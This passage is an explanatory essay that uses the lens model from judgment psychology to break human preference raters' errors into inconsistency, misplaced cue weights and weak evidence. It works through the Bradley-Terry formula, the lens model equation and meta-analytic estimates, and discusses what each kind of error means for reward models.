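# Splitting the errors of human preference raters with the lens model, and what each error means for reward models

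## Preference raters, reward models and the lens model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives any response from an AI system a score, a number meant to track how good the response is. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train chatbots. These people, called raters here, sometimes pick the worse response. Psychologists met a similar problem decades earlier, when they studied how doctors, weather forecasters and other judges estimate things they cannot observe directly. They used the lens model to trace a judge's errors to three sources: the judge is inconsistent, the judge gives the evidence the wrong weights, or the evidence is too weak for anyone to judge well.

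### From a choice to a score

A rating task starts with a prompt and two responses to it. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on training language models, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Response B says the colour comes from the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater reads both and picks A as the better response. The record of that choice is a preference label.

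In real projects, the AI company and the firm that supplies the raters agree on written instructions, often long documents full of corner cases and priorities. In one of Anthropic's early projects, raters marked their choice on an eight-step scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that Anthropic reduced each mark to a plain choice before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Many pairs are also close. The chapter reproduces two ChatGPT responses with nearly the same content that a user had to choose between.

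A large set of such labels still contains no scores. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The formula follows from assuming that every response has a positive strength p and that a rater picks A with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into the sigmoid above and lets the scores take any value, positive or negative. If two responses have equal scores, the rater picks each with probability 0.5. A lead of one point raises the probability of picking the higher-scoring response to about 0.73, two points to 0.88 and three points to 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding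 ten points to every score would not change it.

The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, at the end of the response. For each labelled pair, the training program computes both scores and then a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty across all the labelled pairs, and the finished model can then score responses that no rater has seen.

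The formula allows only for random error. Each response has a stable score, and the rater's choice depends on the scores plus chance. The sigmoid follows if the rater's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, drawn afresh each time from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The rater picks the lower-scored response when the noise outweighs the gap between the scores. Such errors are common when the gap is small and rare when it is large, and they have no other pattern. With enough labels they average out, and the estimated scores converge on their true values.

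Raters' habits do not average out this way. If raters judge quality correctly but also add half a point for every extra hundred words, their choices will fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with quality plus a length bonus as the score. The developer could not detect the bias from the fit, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

The stable score is a strong assumption for other reasons too. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and points out that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and have many dimensions that a single number reduces to one. Preferences can also be circular. If a rater tends to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce all three tendencies.

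### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the language model's responses in place of human raters, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from the starting model. Developers can also use the scores more simply, by generating many responses to each prompt and training on the best-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference labels themselves. All of these methods push the language model towards whatever raters preferred in their labels, including what they preferred by mistake.

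By 2026, human preference labels are one of several sources of training signal. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. Some developers have another AI model make the comparisons. The best-known case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. Others write rubrics, which are lists of explicit requirements. An AI judge marks each requirement, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), checked rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, while preference-based reward models work almost anywhere but need labels and can be opaque.

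According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Some researchers also use preference data to train the models that write rubrics, so a rater's error can reach a system that has no preference-based reward model.

It is hard to establish how much preference data still comes from people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, confirms that the company pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. A month later, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed preference data used during reinforcement learning, but did not separate human from AI choices. Lambert writes that the exact balance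 of human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. Human labels are clearly still in use, though they probably make up a smaller share of preference data than in 2022.

### Criterion, cues and judge

The lens model describes a judge who has to estimate a quantity they can't observe directly, called the criterion. It might be tomorrow's temperature, or how well an applicant will do at university. The judge can observe cues, such as today's temperature or the applicant's school grades. Each cue indicates the criterion imperfectly, and the judge combines the cues into one judgment.

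The usual diagram shows the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens. The lines on the left represent how strongly each cue predicts the criterion, and those on the right represent how strongly each cue affects the judgment. Both strengths are called cue weights here. An arc joining the criterion directly to the judgment represents achievement (r_a), the correlation between the judgments and the criterion over many cases, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

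Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe two complications of the diagram in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. Cues usually correlate with one another, so it can be hard to tell which ones influenced the judge. People also often give different judgments when they see identical cues twice.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond was the first to use the lens model outside the study of perception, in a 1955 paper. Ten clinical psychologists judged the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, and those scores served as the criterion. Each clinician's achievement was the correlation between their judgments and the test scores, and the median across the ten clinicians was 0.47.

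Hammond's contribution was to compare the clinicians' correlation of 0.47, which looks mediocre alone, with the highest they could have achieved. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports the figures from a study by Hammond's student Todd. A regression, the statistical procedure that finds the best weight for each cue, combined the four factors into a prediction of IQ that correlated 0.479 with the test scores. The typical clinician was therefore nearly as accurate as a weighted sum of the four factors could be, and the main limit on accuracy was the information in the inkblots.

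Some clinicians relied on cues that had no validity and others neglected valid cues, differences that the median doesn't show. But the largest improvement came from better evidence, with median achievement rising to 0.64 when the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test.

Hammond also modelled each clinician. A regression on 39 patients estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each factor, and the resulting equation predicted the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85. A weighted sum of four numbers could therefore imitate an expert's judgment fairly closely, although this does not prove that the expert was computing such a sum.

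The lens image predates Hammond's use of it. In 1926 the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider compared perception to a lens, which gathers the scattered rays that come from one point and reunites them. His colleague Egon Brunswik sketched a version of the model in 1934 and published it in full in 1952, crediting Heider with the groundwork (Wolf, 2003, *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*). Heider was unhappy with the result because he thought that it reduced perception to adding up separate signals and that the mind combines them more the way a person solves a puzzle.

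Brunswik made the model quantitative by proposing to measure achievement with a correlation. He attributed poor achievement partly to the "lens" itself, the organism as "an imperfect machine" (quoted in Wolf, 2005, *Brunswik’s original lens model*), but mostly to the environment, where cues are undependable however well anyone reads them. Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to expert judgment.

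### The rater as a judge

The same diagram applies to a rater comparing two chatbot responses. The criterion is which response is better by the standard the project has set, though people disagree about that standard. The rater cannot see the criterion and has to judge from features of the text.

```
 CRITERION               CUES                 JUDGMENT
 (hidden)          (visible to rater)         (the label)

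                 .---- technical terms ----.
                 |---- length -------------|
 which response -|---- tone ---------------|- which response
 is better       |---- cited sources ------|  the rater picks
                 '---- visible mistakes ---'

        '------------ achievement (r_a) ------------'
```

Because the rater is comparing two responses, each cue is a difference between them, such as how much longer A is than B or how many more sources it cites. In the blue sky example, a rater who knows no physics may still notice that response A contains a technical term and a definite mechanism, while response B ends vaguely with "stuff". Those are good cues because people who understand a subject tend to be specific about it, but they are fallible because a language model can attach a technical term to a wrong explanation as fluently as to a correct one.

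Hammond could check his clinicians' judgments against IQ test scores, but most preference data include no record of the right answer. Herring, another of Hammond's students, had the same problem when he asked clinicians to predict from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Without an objective outcome, he could describe how the clinicians used the cues and how much they agreed, but he could not measure their accuracy.

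Suppose a rater wrongly labels response B the better explanation of the blue sky. The rater may have lost concentration near the end of a shift, and would choose A if shown the same pair the next morning. Or the rater may always reward a casual tone, and would make the same mistake again. A careful rater can also fail. Suppose two responses give different years for the signing of an obscure treaty. They are equally long and fluent, neither cites a source, and the rater has no time to look the treaty up. Nothing on the screen indicates which year is correct, so even a rater who used the cues perfectly would be right only half the time.

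These three errors look identical in the data set, where each is one wrong label, but they need very different remedies. Four more raters would probably outvote the tired one, but they would not help if all five share a taste for casual answers or are all guessing at a date. Hammond's clinicians gained most from additional evidence, and a course on how to weigh inkblot scores would have done little to raise their 0.47. A developer therefore needs to know whether a rater's error came from inconsistency, misplaced weight on the cues, or cues that could not settle the matter, and how the answer should change the way they collect labels and build a reward model from them.

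## The lens model equation, term by term

The lens model equation quantifies the three sources of error. It expresses a judge's achievement, r_a, in terms of the match between the judge's cue weights and the right ones, the predictability of the task, and how consistently the judge applies those weights. A remainder term covers whatever the cues leave out. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a first version in 1964. Later that year the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker simplified it by replacing a sum of differences between cue weights with a single correlation, and researchers have mostly used his form since.

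Using the equation requires the cue values, the judgment and the criterion for each of many cases. When a rater compares chatbot responses, each pair is a case. Suppose that raters mark on a fine scale how much better response A is than response B, and that someone has established how much better it really is. Graded marks make the logic easier to follow than ordinary preference labels, which record only a choice and require a modified equation.

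### Two regressions on the same cues

The equation rests on two regressions, one for each side of the lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them in this form:

Y_e = β_e1 X_1 + β_e2 X_2 + … + β_ek X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s1 X_1 + β_s2 X_2 + … + β_sk X_k + ε_s

Y_e is the criterion (e for environment) and Y_s is the judgment (s for subject, the person judging). The X's are the k cues, and the β's are the cue weights. Each ε is a residual, the part of the criterion or the judgment that the weighted sum of cues doesn't account for. The regression weights are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

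In an example with two cues, X_1 is how many fewer visible mistakes A contains than B, and X_2 is how many more sources A cites. Every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two cues are uncorrelated. The criterion's weights are 0.64 for mistakes and 0.48 for sources, a ratio of four to three. A rater whose weights are 0.20 for mistakes and 0.60 for sources instead cares three times as much about sources as about mistakes.

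### From the regressions to the equation

On this scale, the correlation between two variables equals their covariance. Write Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s for the two predictions, meaning the weighted sums without the residuals. Then

r_a = cov(Ŷ_e + ε_e, Ŷ_s + ε_s)

= cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) + cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

The two middle terms are zero. A regression's residuals do not correlate with any of its cues, because if they did, changing that cue's weight would shrink the residuals further. Both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, so the residuals cannot correlate with either prediction.

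This step fails if the two regressions use different cues. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to that case.

The two remaining covariances can be rewritten as correlations, since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The criterion has a variance of 1, which splits into a predicted part and a residual part. The predicted part is R_e², where R_e is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction. So Ŷ_e has a standard deviation of R_e, and ε_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds on the judgment side with R_s. If G is the correlation between the two predictions and C the correlation between the two residuals, the result is

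**r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)**

With uncorrelated cues, each R is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and G is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by R_e R_s. For the rater who overvalues sources, R_e is 0.80, R_s is 0.63 and G is 0.82. If C is zero, achievement is 0.82 × 0.80 × 0.63, or about 0.42.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a "precise, mathematical identity". It holds for any set of cases used to fit the two regressions, however the judge reached the judgments. We need psychological assumptions only to interpret G as knowledge or a low R_s as carelessness.

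### What moves each term

Task predictability (R_e) is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It depends on the task and on the researcher's list of cues, so the judge cannot change it. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, include a study in which the same small group of weather forecasters made several kinds of forecast. Their temperature forecasts correlated 0.96 with the actual temperatures, but their precipitation forecasts reached only 0.71 to 0.74. The most likely reason is that rain is harder to predict from the data forecasters have.

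R_e also falls when the criterion is noisy. If the "true" quality of a response comes from an expert panel whose members disagree at random, no set of cues can predict the panel's verdict perfectly.

Matching (G) is the correlation between the two predictions. It measures how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best use, leaving aside the judge's inconsistency and the task's unpredictability. G depends only on the proportions of the weights. A rater who gives mistakes and sources weights of 0.32 and 0.24 has the same G as one who gives them 0.64 and 0.48, because both ratios are four to three. Small departures from the right ratio lower G only slightly. In the example, equal weights for mistakes and sources would still give a G of 0.99, while a rater who ignored mistakes would have a G of 0.60.

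An experiment with nurses shows how G can change while consistency does not. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* compares nurses' judgments of patients described on paper with their judgments of realistic physical simulations. The nurses were less accurate with the simulations. Their G was significantly lower, but they applied their knowledge just as steadily and were no less consistent when they judged a case twice. They were less accurate because they used the vital signs and symptoms in a way that fitted the outcome less well. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished this from erratic judgment caused by the distractions of a more lifelike setting.

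Policy fit (R_s) is the correlation between a rater's judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them. Tiredness, distraction and changes of mind all lower it. An incomplete list of cues lowers it too, so a rater who steadily rewards humour will look erratic if the researcher did not measure humour. Many authors call R_s "consistency", which is accurate only if the list is complete and the rater judges by a weighted sum of the cues. If R_s rose to 1 while G and R_e stayed the same, achievement would equal G R_e, which is also the accuracy of a regression model of the rater's judgments used in place of the rater.

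Unmodelled agreement (C) is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that the weighted cues miss, such as an unlisted cue or cues that matter only in combination. Results from Hammond's ten clinicians hint at this. Even with perfect matching, multiplying the 0.479 that the Rorschach factors allowed by the 0.85 fit of the clinicians' models gives only 0.41. Reaching their actual median of 0.47 would take a C of about 0.14. This evidence is weak because the medians may come from different clinicians, and because the 0.85 was measured on patients the models had not seen, so it probably understates R_s.

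The effect of C depends on how much the regressions leave unexplained. When R_e and R_s are both 0.8, each square root is 0.6, so C is multiplied by 0.36. When R_e and R_s are both 0.5, C is multiplied by 0.75. A rater can therefore exceed the limit that R_e seems to set, but only if the list of cues omits something that matters.

### Three raters with the same achievement

Ana, Ben and Carla are imaginary raters who each have an achievement of 0.48. If the marks and the true differences follow normal distributions, each rater favours the better response in about 66 per cent of pairs. C is zero for all three. The table gives the weight for mistakes first, then the weight for sources.

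| Rater | Criterion's weights | Rater's weights | G | R_e | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.64, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 0.64, 0.48 | 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Carla | 0.384, 0.288 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

Ana weighs mistakes and sources in exactly the right ratio, but her marks contain a lot of noise. The cues account for only 36 per cent of the variance in her marks (0.6 squared). If she applied those weights consistently, her achievement would reach 0.80. Explaining that mistakes matter more than sources would not help, since she already weighs them that way.

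Ben counts sources and ignores mistakes. His marks have no noise, so he would give the same ones next week. They correlate 0.48 with the criterion because the number of sources does. He too could reach 0.80, but only by changing what he looks at.

Carla uses the two cues as well as possible, but she scores only 0.48 because she works on a subject where mistakes are hard to see and citations are little help. The developer can improve her marks only by giving her additional resources, such as a search engine, more time or a reference answer.

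A developer who asked all three to rate the same pairs twice would quickly notice Ana's inconsistency. Her two sets of marks would correlate only 0.36 if all the variation in them that the cues don't explain is fresh noise each time. Ben and Carla would both repeat their marks perfectly, so the developer would need a criterion to compare those marks against to see that one of them is misusing the evidence and the other is using it as well as anyone could.

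### Five decades of estimates

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006 that reported full or nearly full results for the equation. They covered 259 task environments, each a particular judgment task under particular conditions. On average, each environment had 19 participants who made 88 judgments apiece, and the total was almost 320,000 judgments. The table gives the means for all environments and for some subgroups.

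| Task environments | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Practice during the study | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| No such practice | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
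| Novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Three of the overall means are close to 0.8, but the individual values vary widely. Matching ranged from about zero to 1, and its median of 0.91 is well above its mean because a minority of tasks with very poor matching pulled the mean down. The mean for C is less reliable than the others because many experimental papers reported no value for it. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those papers, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data.

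Across environments, achievement correlated 0.77 with G, 0.52 with R_s and 0.40 with R_e. Accuracy was therefore more closely related to how well people matched the task than to how predictable the task was. G and R_s were almost uncorrelated with R_e, so people used the available evidence about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones.

Matching (G) was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, while policy fit (R_s) stayed at about 0.8. People seem to weigh cues less accurately when there are more of them, but just as consistently. Other differences between the studies may explain some of the drop in G. All 48 field studies had more than three cues, compared with about a quarter of the laboratory studies.

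Matching also depended on how the task weighted the cues. It averaged 0.91 where all cues mattered equally and 0.80 where each cue outweighed all the smaller ones combined. R_s was also lower in these lopsided tasks, at 0.74 against 0.82 in the others. Rating instructions often require lopsided weights, for example when a factual error should count for more than tone, length and formatting combined. If the pattern carries over to preference rating, raters will find such instructions hard to follow.

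The overall averages are probably too high for preference raters. A pair of chatbot responses offers far more than three cues, and in most of the 259 environments participants practised over many trials, often with feedback, which many raters never get. G is about 0.7 in both the row for many cues and the row for no practice, and that is a better first guess for raters than 0.81. It is still a guess, because none of these studies asked participants to compare texts written by a language model.

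Raters also have to find the cues in the text themselves. Among environments with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth compared 27 in which judges had to work out the cue values with 67 in which the experimenter supplied them. The judges who worked them out matched the task better (G of 0.80 against 0.67) and achieved more (0.62 against 0.46), although their R_s was lower (0.75 against 0.83). Across all environments, C was 0.13 when judges found their own cues and 0.03 when they did not. Judges who found their own cues were evidently using information that the researchers had not listed, and we should expect the same of anyone who reads a whole response.

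Experts had a lower G than novices, but they also tended to face less predictable tasks and had a higher C, which suggests that they relied on things a weighted sum does not capture. After adjusting for both differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent, but they found no effect of expertise on matching or achievement. The comparison is mostly between different people doing different tasks, so it does not show that a physician and a novice would rate the same medical answers equally well.

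Karelaia and Hogarth published a revised analysis a year later as *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), with 249 environments from 86 papers. Their main conclusions were still that achievement was fairly high on average and that people could do similarly well in noisy and predictable tasks. For tasks without practice, the published means are 0.41 for achievement, 0.63 for matching, 0.71 for task predictability and 0.80 for policy fit, close to those in the working paper.

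Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found a similar mean achievement of 0.42 across 43 tasks with 1,032 people. The means for individual fields ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professional areas. The overall mean is therefore a poor guide to achievement in any one field, and the same may be true of an average over a rating project that mixes poems, medical questions and computer code.

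### What measurement error does to the averages

These averages don't correct for random error in the judgments or criterion values. A test score used as a criterion would be slightly different on another day, and so would many judgments. This error shrinks correlations. If judgments have a retest reliability of 0.73, meaning that two rounds of judgments on the same cases correlate 0.73, their correlation with anything else is about 85 per cent (the square root of 0.73) of what it would be if the judgments had no random error.

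Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for this in 49 tasks from 31 studies, leaving out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. Where a study reported no reliability, they borrowed one, such as 0.73 for medical judgments. They assumed 0.90 for education, psychology and the mixed group, which is higher than the 0.78 average from earlier research, to avoid overcorrecting. They did not correct objective criteria such as survival times.

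| Term | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Policy fit (R_s) | 0.77 | 0.85 |

All four terms rise, and matching rises most. The change is larger in medicine, where R_s rises from 0.81 to 0.96 and R_e from 0.67 to 0.92.

After the correction, though, R_s measures only how well a weighted sum of cues fits the judge's stable opinions. A low retest reliability means that the judge contradicts himself, and this inconsistency is a large part of what R_s should measure. A reward model trains on labels that still contain the inconsistency, so a developer who wants to know how accurate the labels are needs the uncorrected value.

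The case for correcting G is also weaker than it looks. Random noise in the judgments goes into the residual and does not bias the estimated weights. When there are few cases, noise does make the weights less precise, which makes G too low, but this problem would mostly disappear with thousands of labels per rater.

### What the equation takes for granted

The equation is an identity, so it always holds for the data at hand, but its terms can mislead. This can happen when a cue helps only up to a point. Suppose that quality depends only on length, that 300 words is ideal, and that the responses in the sample are spread evenly on both sides of 300. A rater who scores each response by exactly this rule has an achievement of 1. But a straight line through these data is flat, because longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. R_e and R_s are therefore both zero, and C accounts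 for all of the rater's achievement. A researcher who looked only at the first half of the equation would conclude that the task was unpredictable and the rater erratic. Adding the distance from 300 words as a cue would fix this, but the researcher would first have to suspect that there is an ideal length.

The regressions also give each judge one set of weights for all cases. But judges switch between cues, for instance when one is missing or when they learn something on the job. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, object that the equation cannot show when a person changes their use of the cues, even though R_s and C may reflect some of the change. A rater who perfectly follows one set of instructions in March and a new set in April will look inconsistent if a researcher pools the two months. Scholten and colleagues built a model in which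 people grow more sensitive to the better cues with experience, and fitted it to choices and response times from learning experiments.

Individual cue weights are unstable when the cues are correlated, as length and number of sources usually are. If these two correlate at 0.8, the uncertainty around each weight is about 1.7 times what it would be with uncorrelated cues, and at 0.95 it is 3.2 times as large. One batch of labels from a rater could then yield weights on which length seems to matter and sources do not, and a second batch from the same rater could yield the reverse. The prediction from the two cues together is much more stable, and so is G.

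But G is less informative when cues are correlated. Suppose length predicts quality, sources add nothing once length is known, and the rater looks only at sources. If the two cues were uncorrelated, G would be zero. If their correlation is 0.8, G is also 0.8, which looks like good matching even though the rater uses the wrong cue. The rater's marks will be fairly accurate only while longer responses also cite more sources. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, worked out some of the mathematics of matching, and Karelaia and Hogarth credit him with showing that mathematical constraints limit what G can mean. They found little sign of the problem in their own data, perhaps because many of the experiments used a few uncorrelated cues, unlike real responses.

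Small samples can distort the results even more. One study that Kaufmann and colleagues include asked psychologists and case managers to predict violence by 33 prison inmates from 17 cues, and their achievement was about zero. With 33 cases, a regression on 17 cues of pure noise should produce an R of roughly 0.7, because the weights fit chance patterns in the data. Researchers can guard against this by testing the fitted weights on new cases, as Hammond did with his second group of 39 patients.

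The equation also misses errors that correlation does not detect. A rater who marks every response A two points too high can still score a perfect 1, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the equation in effect penalises errors by their square and equally in both directions. For a developer, a rater who prefers dangerous medical advice to a safe answer makes a worse mistake than one who prefers a clumsy poem, even if both marks are equally far off.

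The lens model equation does not divide a rater's error into a share from inconsistency and a share from bad weights, because its terms multiply. Take a rater with G, R_e and R_s all at 0.8, very near the averages in the working paper, and C at zero. Achievement is 0.8³, or 0.51, which is 0.49 short of perfect. Raising any one term to 1 gains 0.13. Three such gains total 0.38, leaving 0.11 of the shortfall unassigned. If the developer raises the terms to 1 one after another, the gains are 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. These add up to 0.49, but whichever term is raised last gets the largest share.

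Dividing the credit among the terms requires a rule, such as averaging over every possible order or taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Logarithms work only if C is zero and all the terms are positive. Neither rule accounts for terms that change together in practice. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, judges were more consistent when the task was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52 between R_e and R_s. Giving raters better evidence might therefore also make them more consistent, and no formula can determine which of the two improvements should get the credit.

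## Estimating the terms from pairwise choices

The lens model equation requires a number for every judgment, but a preference label records only which of two responses the rater picked. A researcher can assume that the label depends on an unobserved number, which is how much better response A seemed to the rater than response B, and that the rater picks A when this number is above zero. The researcher then uses the differences between the two responses as cues and fits a regression designed for yes-or-no outcomes instead of an ordinary one.

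### Two regressions on differences

Write d_1 for the difference between A and B on the first cue, d_2 for the difference on the second, and so on. If the first cue is length, d_1 is the number of words by which A exceeds B. For each pair,

E = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_k d_k + v

J = b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + … + b_k d_k + u

E is how much better A really is, and J is how much better it seems to the rater. The a's and b's are the cue weights, and v and u stand for everything the listed cues leave out. A probit model finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely if u follows a normal distribution. A logit model, also called logistic regression, does the same for a distribution with slightly heavier tails. The two usually lead to the same conclusions.

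The logit version is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of cues as the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that reward learning from preferences is a binary logit, which economists have long used to study consumers' choices. Training a reward model is therefore the same kind of regression, except that a neural network learns the features from the text. The lens model instead needs a short, readable list of cues, because it compares the rater's weights on them with the right ones.

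Taking differences removes whatever the two responses share, such as the topic and the difficulty of the prompt. It also assumes that a hundred extra words matter as much going from 50 to 150 as from 900 to 1,000, and equally for every prompt. If length helps in essays and hurts in factual answers, the researcher needs a separate weight for each kind of prompt. Adding a constant to J captures the habit of picking whichever response appears first.

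The terms of the equation carry over to pairwise choices. In the earlier example, Ana gave mistakes and sources weights of 0.48 and 0.36, and noise made up the remaining 0.64 of the variance in her marks. A probit model of her choices sets the standard deviation of the noise to 1, which raises the weights to 0.60 and 0.45. The squares of these weights add up to 0.56, so the cues account for 0.56 out of 1.56, or 36 per cent of the variance, and R_s is 0.6, as it was for her graded marks. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums across all pairs. C is the correlation between u and v, which a bivariate probit model estimates by fitting both regressions together.

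Ben is harder to handle because his choices contain no noise. He always picks the response with more sources, so a larger weight on sources always fits his choices better, and the estimated weight grows without limit. The same can happen by chance with a noisy rater if there are few pairs and many cues. Most statistical software can prevent this by penalising large weights.

### Nurses' yes-or-no judgments

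Medical researchers have compared ways of estimating these terms from yes-or-no judgments, though not from pairwise choices. In *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, Hamm and Yang (2016) reused data from the experiment in which nurses judged patients on paper and in physical simulations. Each nurse classified each patient as at risk or not, and each patient either had a bad outcome or did not.

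Hamm and Yang estimated the terms in four ways. The first used linear regression for both the nurses' judgments and the patients' outcomes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The second used logistic regression for both. The other two used the nurses' confidence ratings to place each yes or no on a scale, so that a confident yes and a hesitant yes received different values. Both used linear regression for these values, but one used linear regression for the outcomes and the other used logistic regression.

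The logistic version requires a longer equation. In the 2016 newsletter of the Brunswik Society, an association of researchers who work with the lens model, Hamm and Yang give a formula that Stewart refined from an earlier suggestion by Cooksey. In simplified notation it is

r_a = G s_e s_s + C_1 t_e t_s + C_2 t_e s_s + C_3 s_e t_s

Here s_e and s_s are the standard deviations of the predicted probabilities for the criterion and the judgment, and t_e and t_s are the standard deviations of the residuals. Each is divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. In ordinary regression the last two terms are zero, because the residuals cannot correlate with a weighted sum of the cues. A logistic prediction is a curved function of that sum, so the residuals for the criterion can correlate with the predictions for the judgment, and vice versa.

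The logistic version explained the largest share of the nurses' achievement, the linear version explained the smallest, and the two versions with confidence ratings fell in between. Using confidence ratings also slightly raised measured achievement. But with a small set of patients, the logistic version was more affected by correlated cues than either of the purely linear versions. The cue that mattered most differed between methods for up to a quarter of the nurses. The estimated difference between paper and simulated patients varied much less between methods, which suggests that comparisons between groups are more reliable than claims about which cues matter to one judge.

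Hamm and Yang call the advantages of the general formula "rather small" in these data and in two data sets from the lens model researcher Beckstead. They still recommend it, provided that judges see enough cases and the cues are not too highly correlated. Raters who work on a project for weeks usually see enough cases, but the cues in preference data are often too highly correlated, because longer responses also tend to contain more sources, headings and detail.

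The nurses had to do extra work to give confidence ratings, but some preference raters already provide something similar, such as the raters in Anthropic's early project, who used an eight-step scale. A researcher could use the full scale for the judgment side of the lens even if the developer trains the reward model only on which response each rater chose.

If a rater both scores responses and chooses between them, a developer can also check whether the scores agree with the choices. Beckstead's bifocal lens model compares clinicians' numerical estimates of risk with their yes-or-no decisions to act. He calls the correlation between the two "cohesion" and splits it into terms much like those of the original equation. In his data, cohesion had little or no relation to achievement. If the same is true of preference raters, a developer cannot assume that raters whose scores agree with their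 choices are accurate.

The selection of cases can also change which weights count as correct. In an abstract for the Brunswik Society's 2017 meeting, Hamm, Kaufmann and two colleagues describe a database of patients with fever in which they varied the proportion who had a given disease. They warn that the standard for judging a clinician might then depend on "arbitrary stimulus-set-design decisions". Developers make similar decisions when they choose pairs for raters to compare. If they oversample prompts about medicine, accuracy will probably have a larger weight in the criterion, and a rater trained on everyday chat will seem to weigh the cues badly.

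### From correlations to agreement rates

Machine-learning researchers usually report how often a rater agrees with a reference label, while the lens model equation works with correlations. If E and J follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, a simple formula connects the two:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

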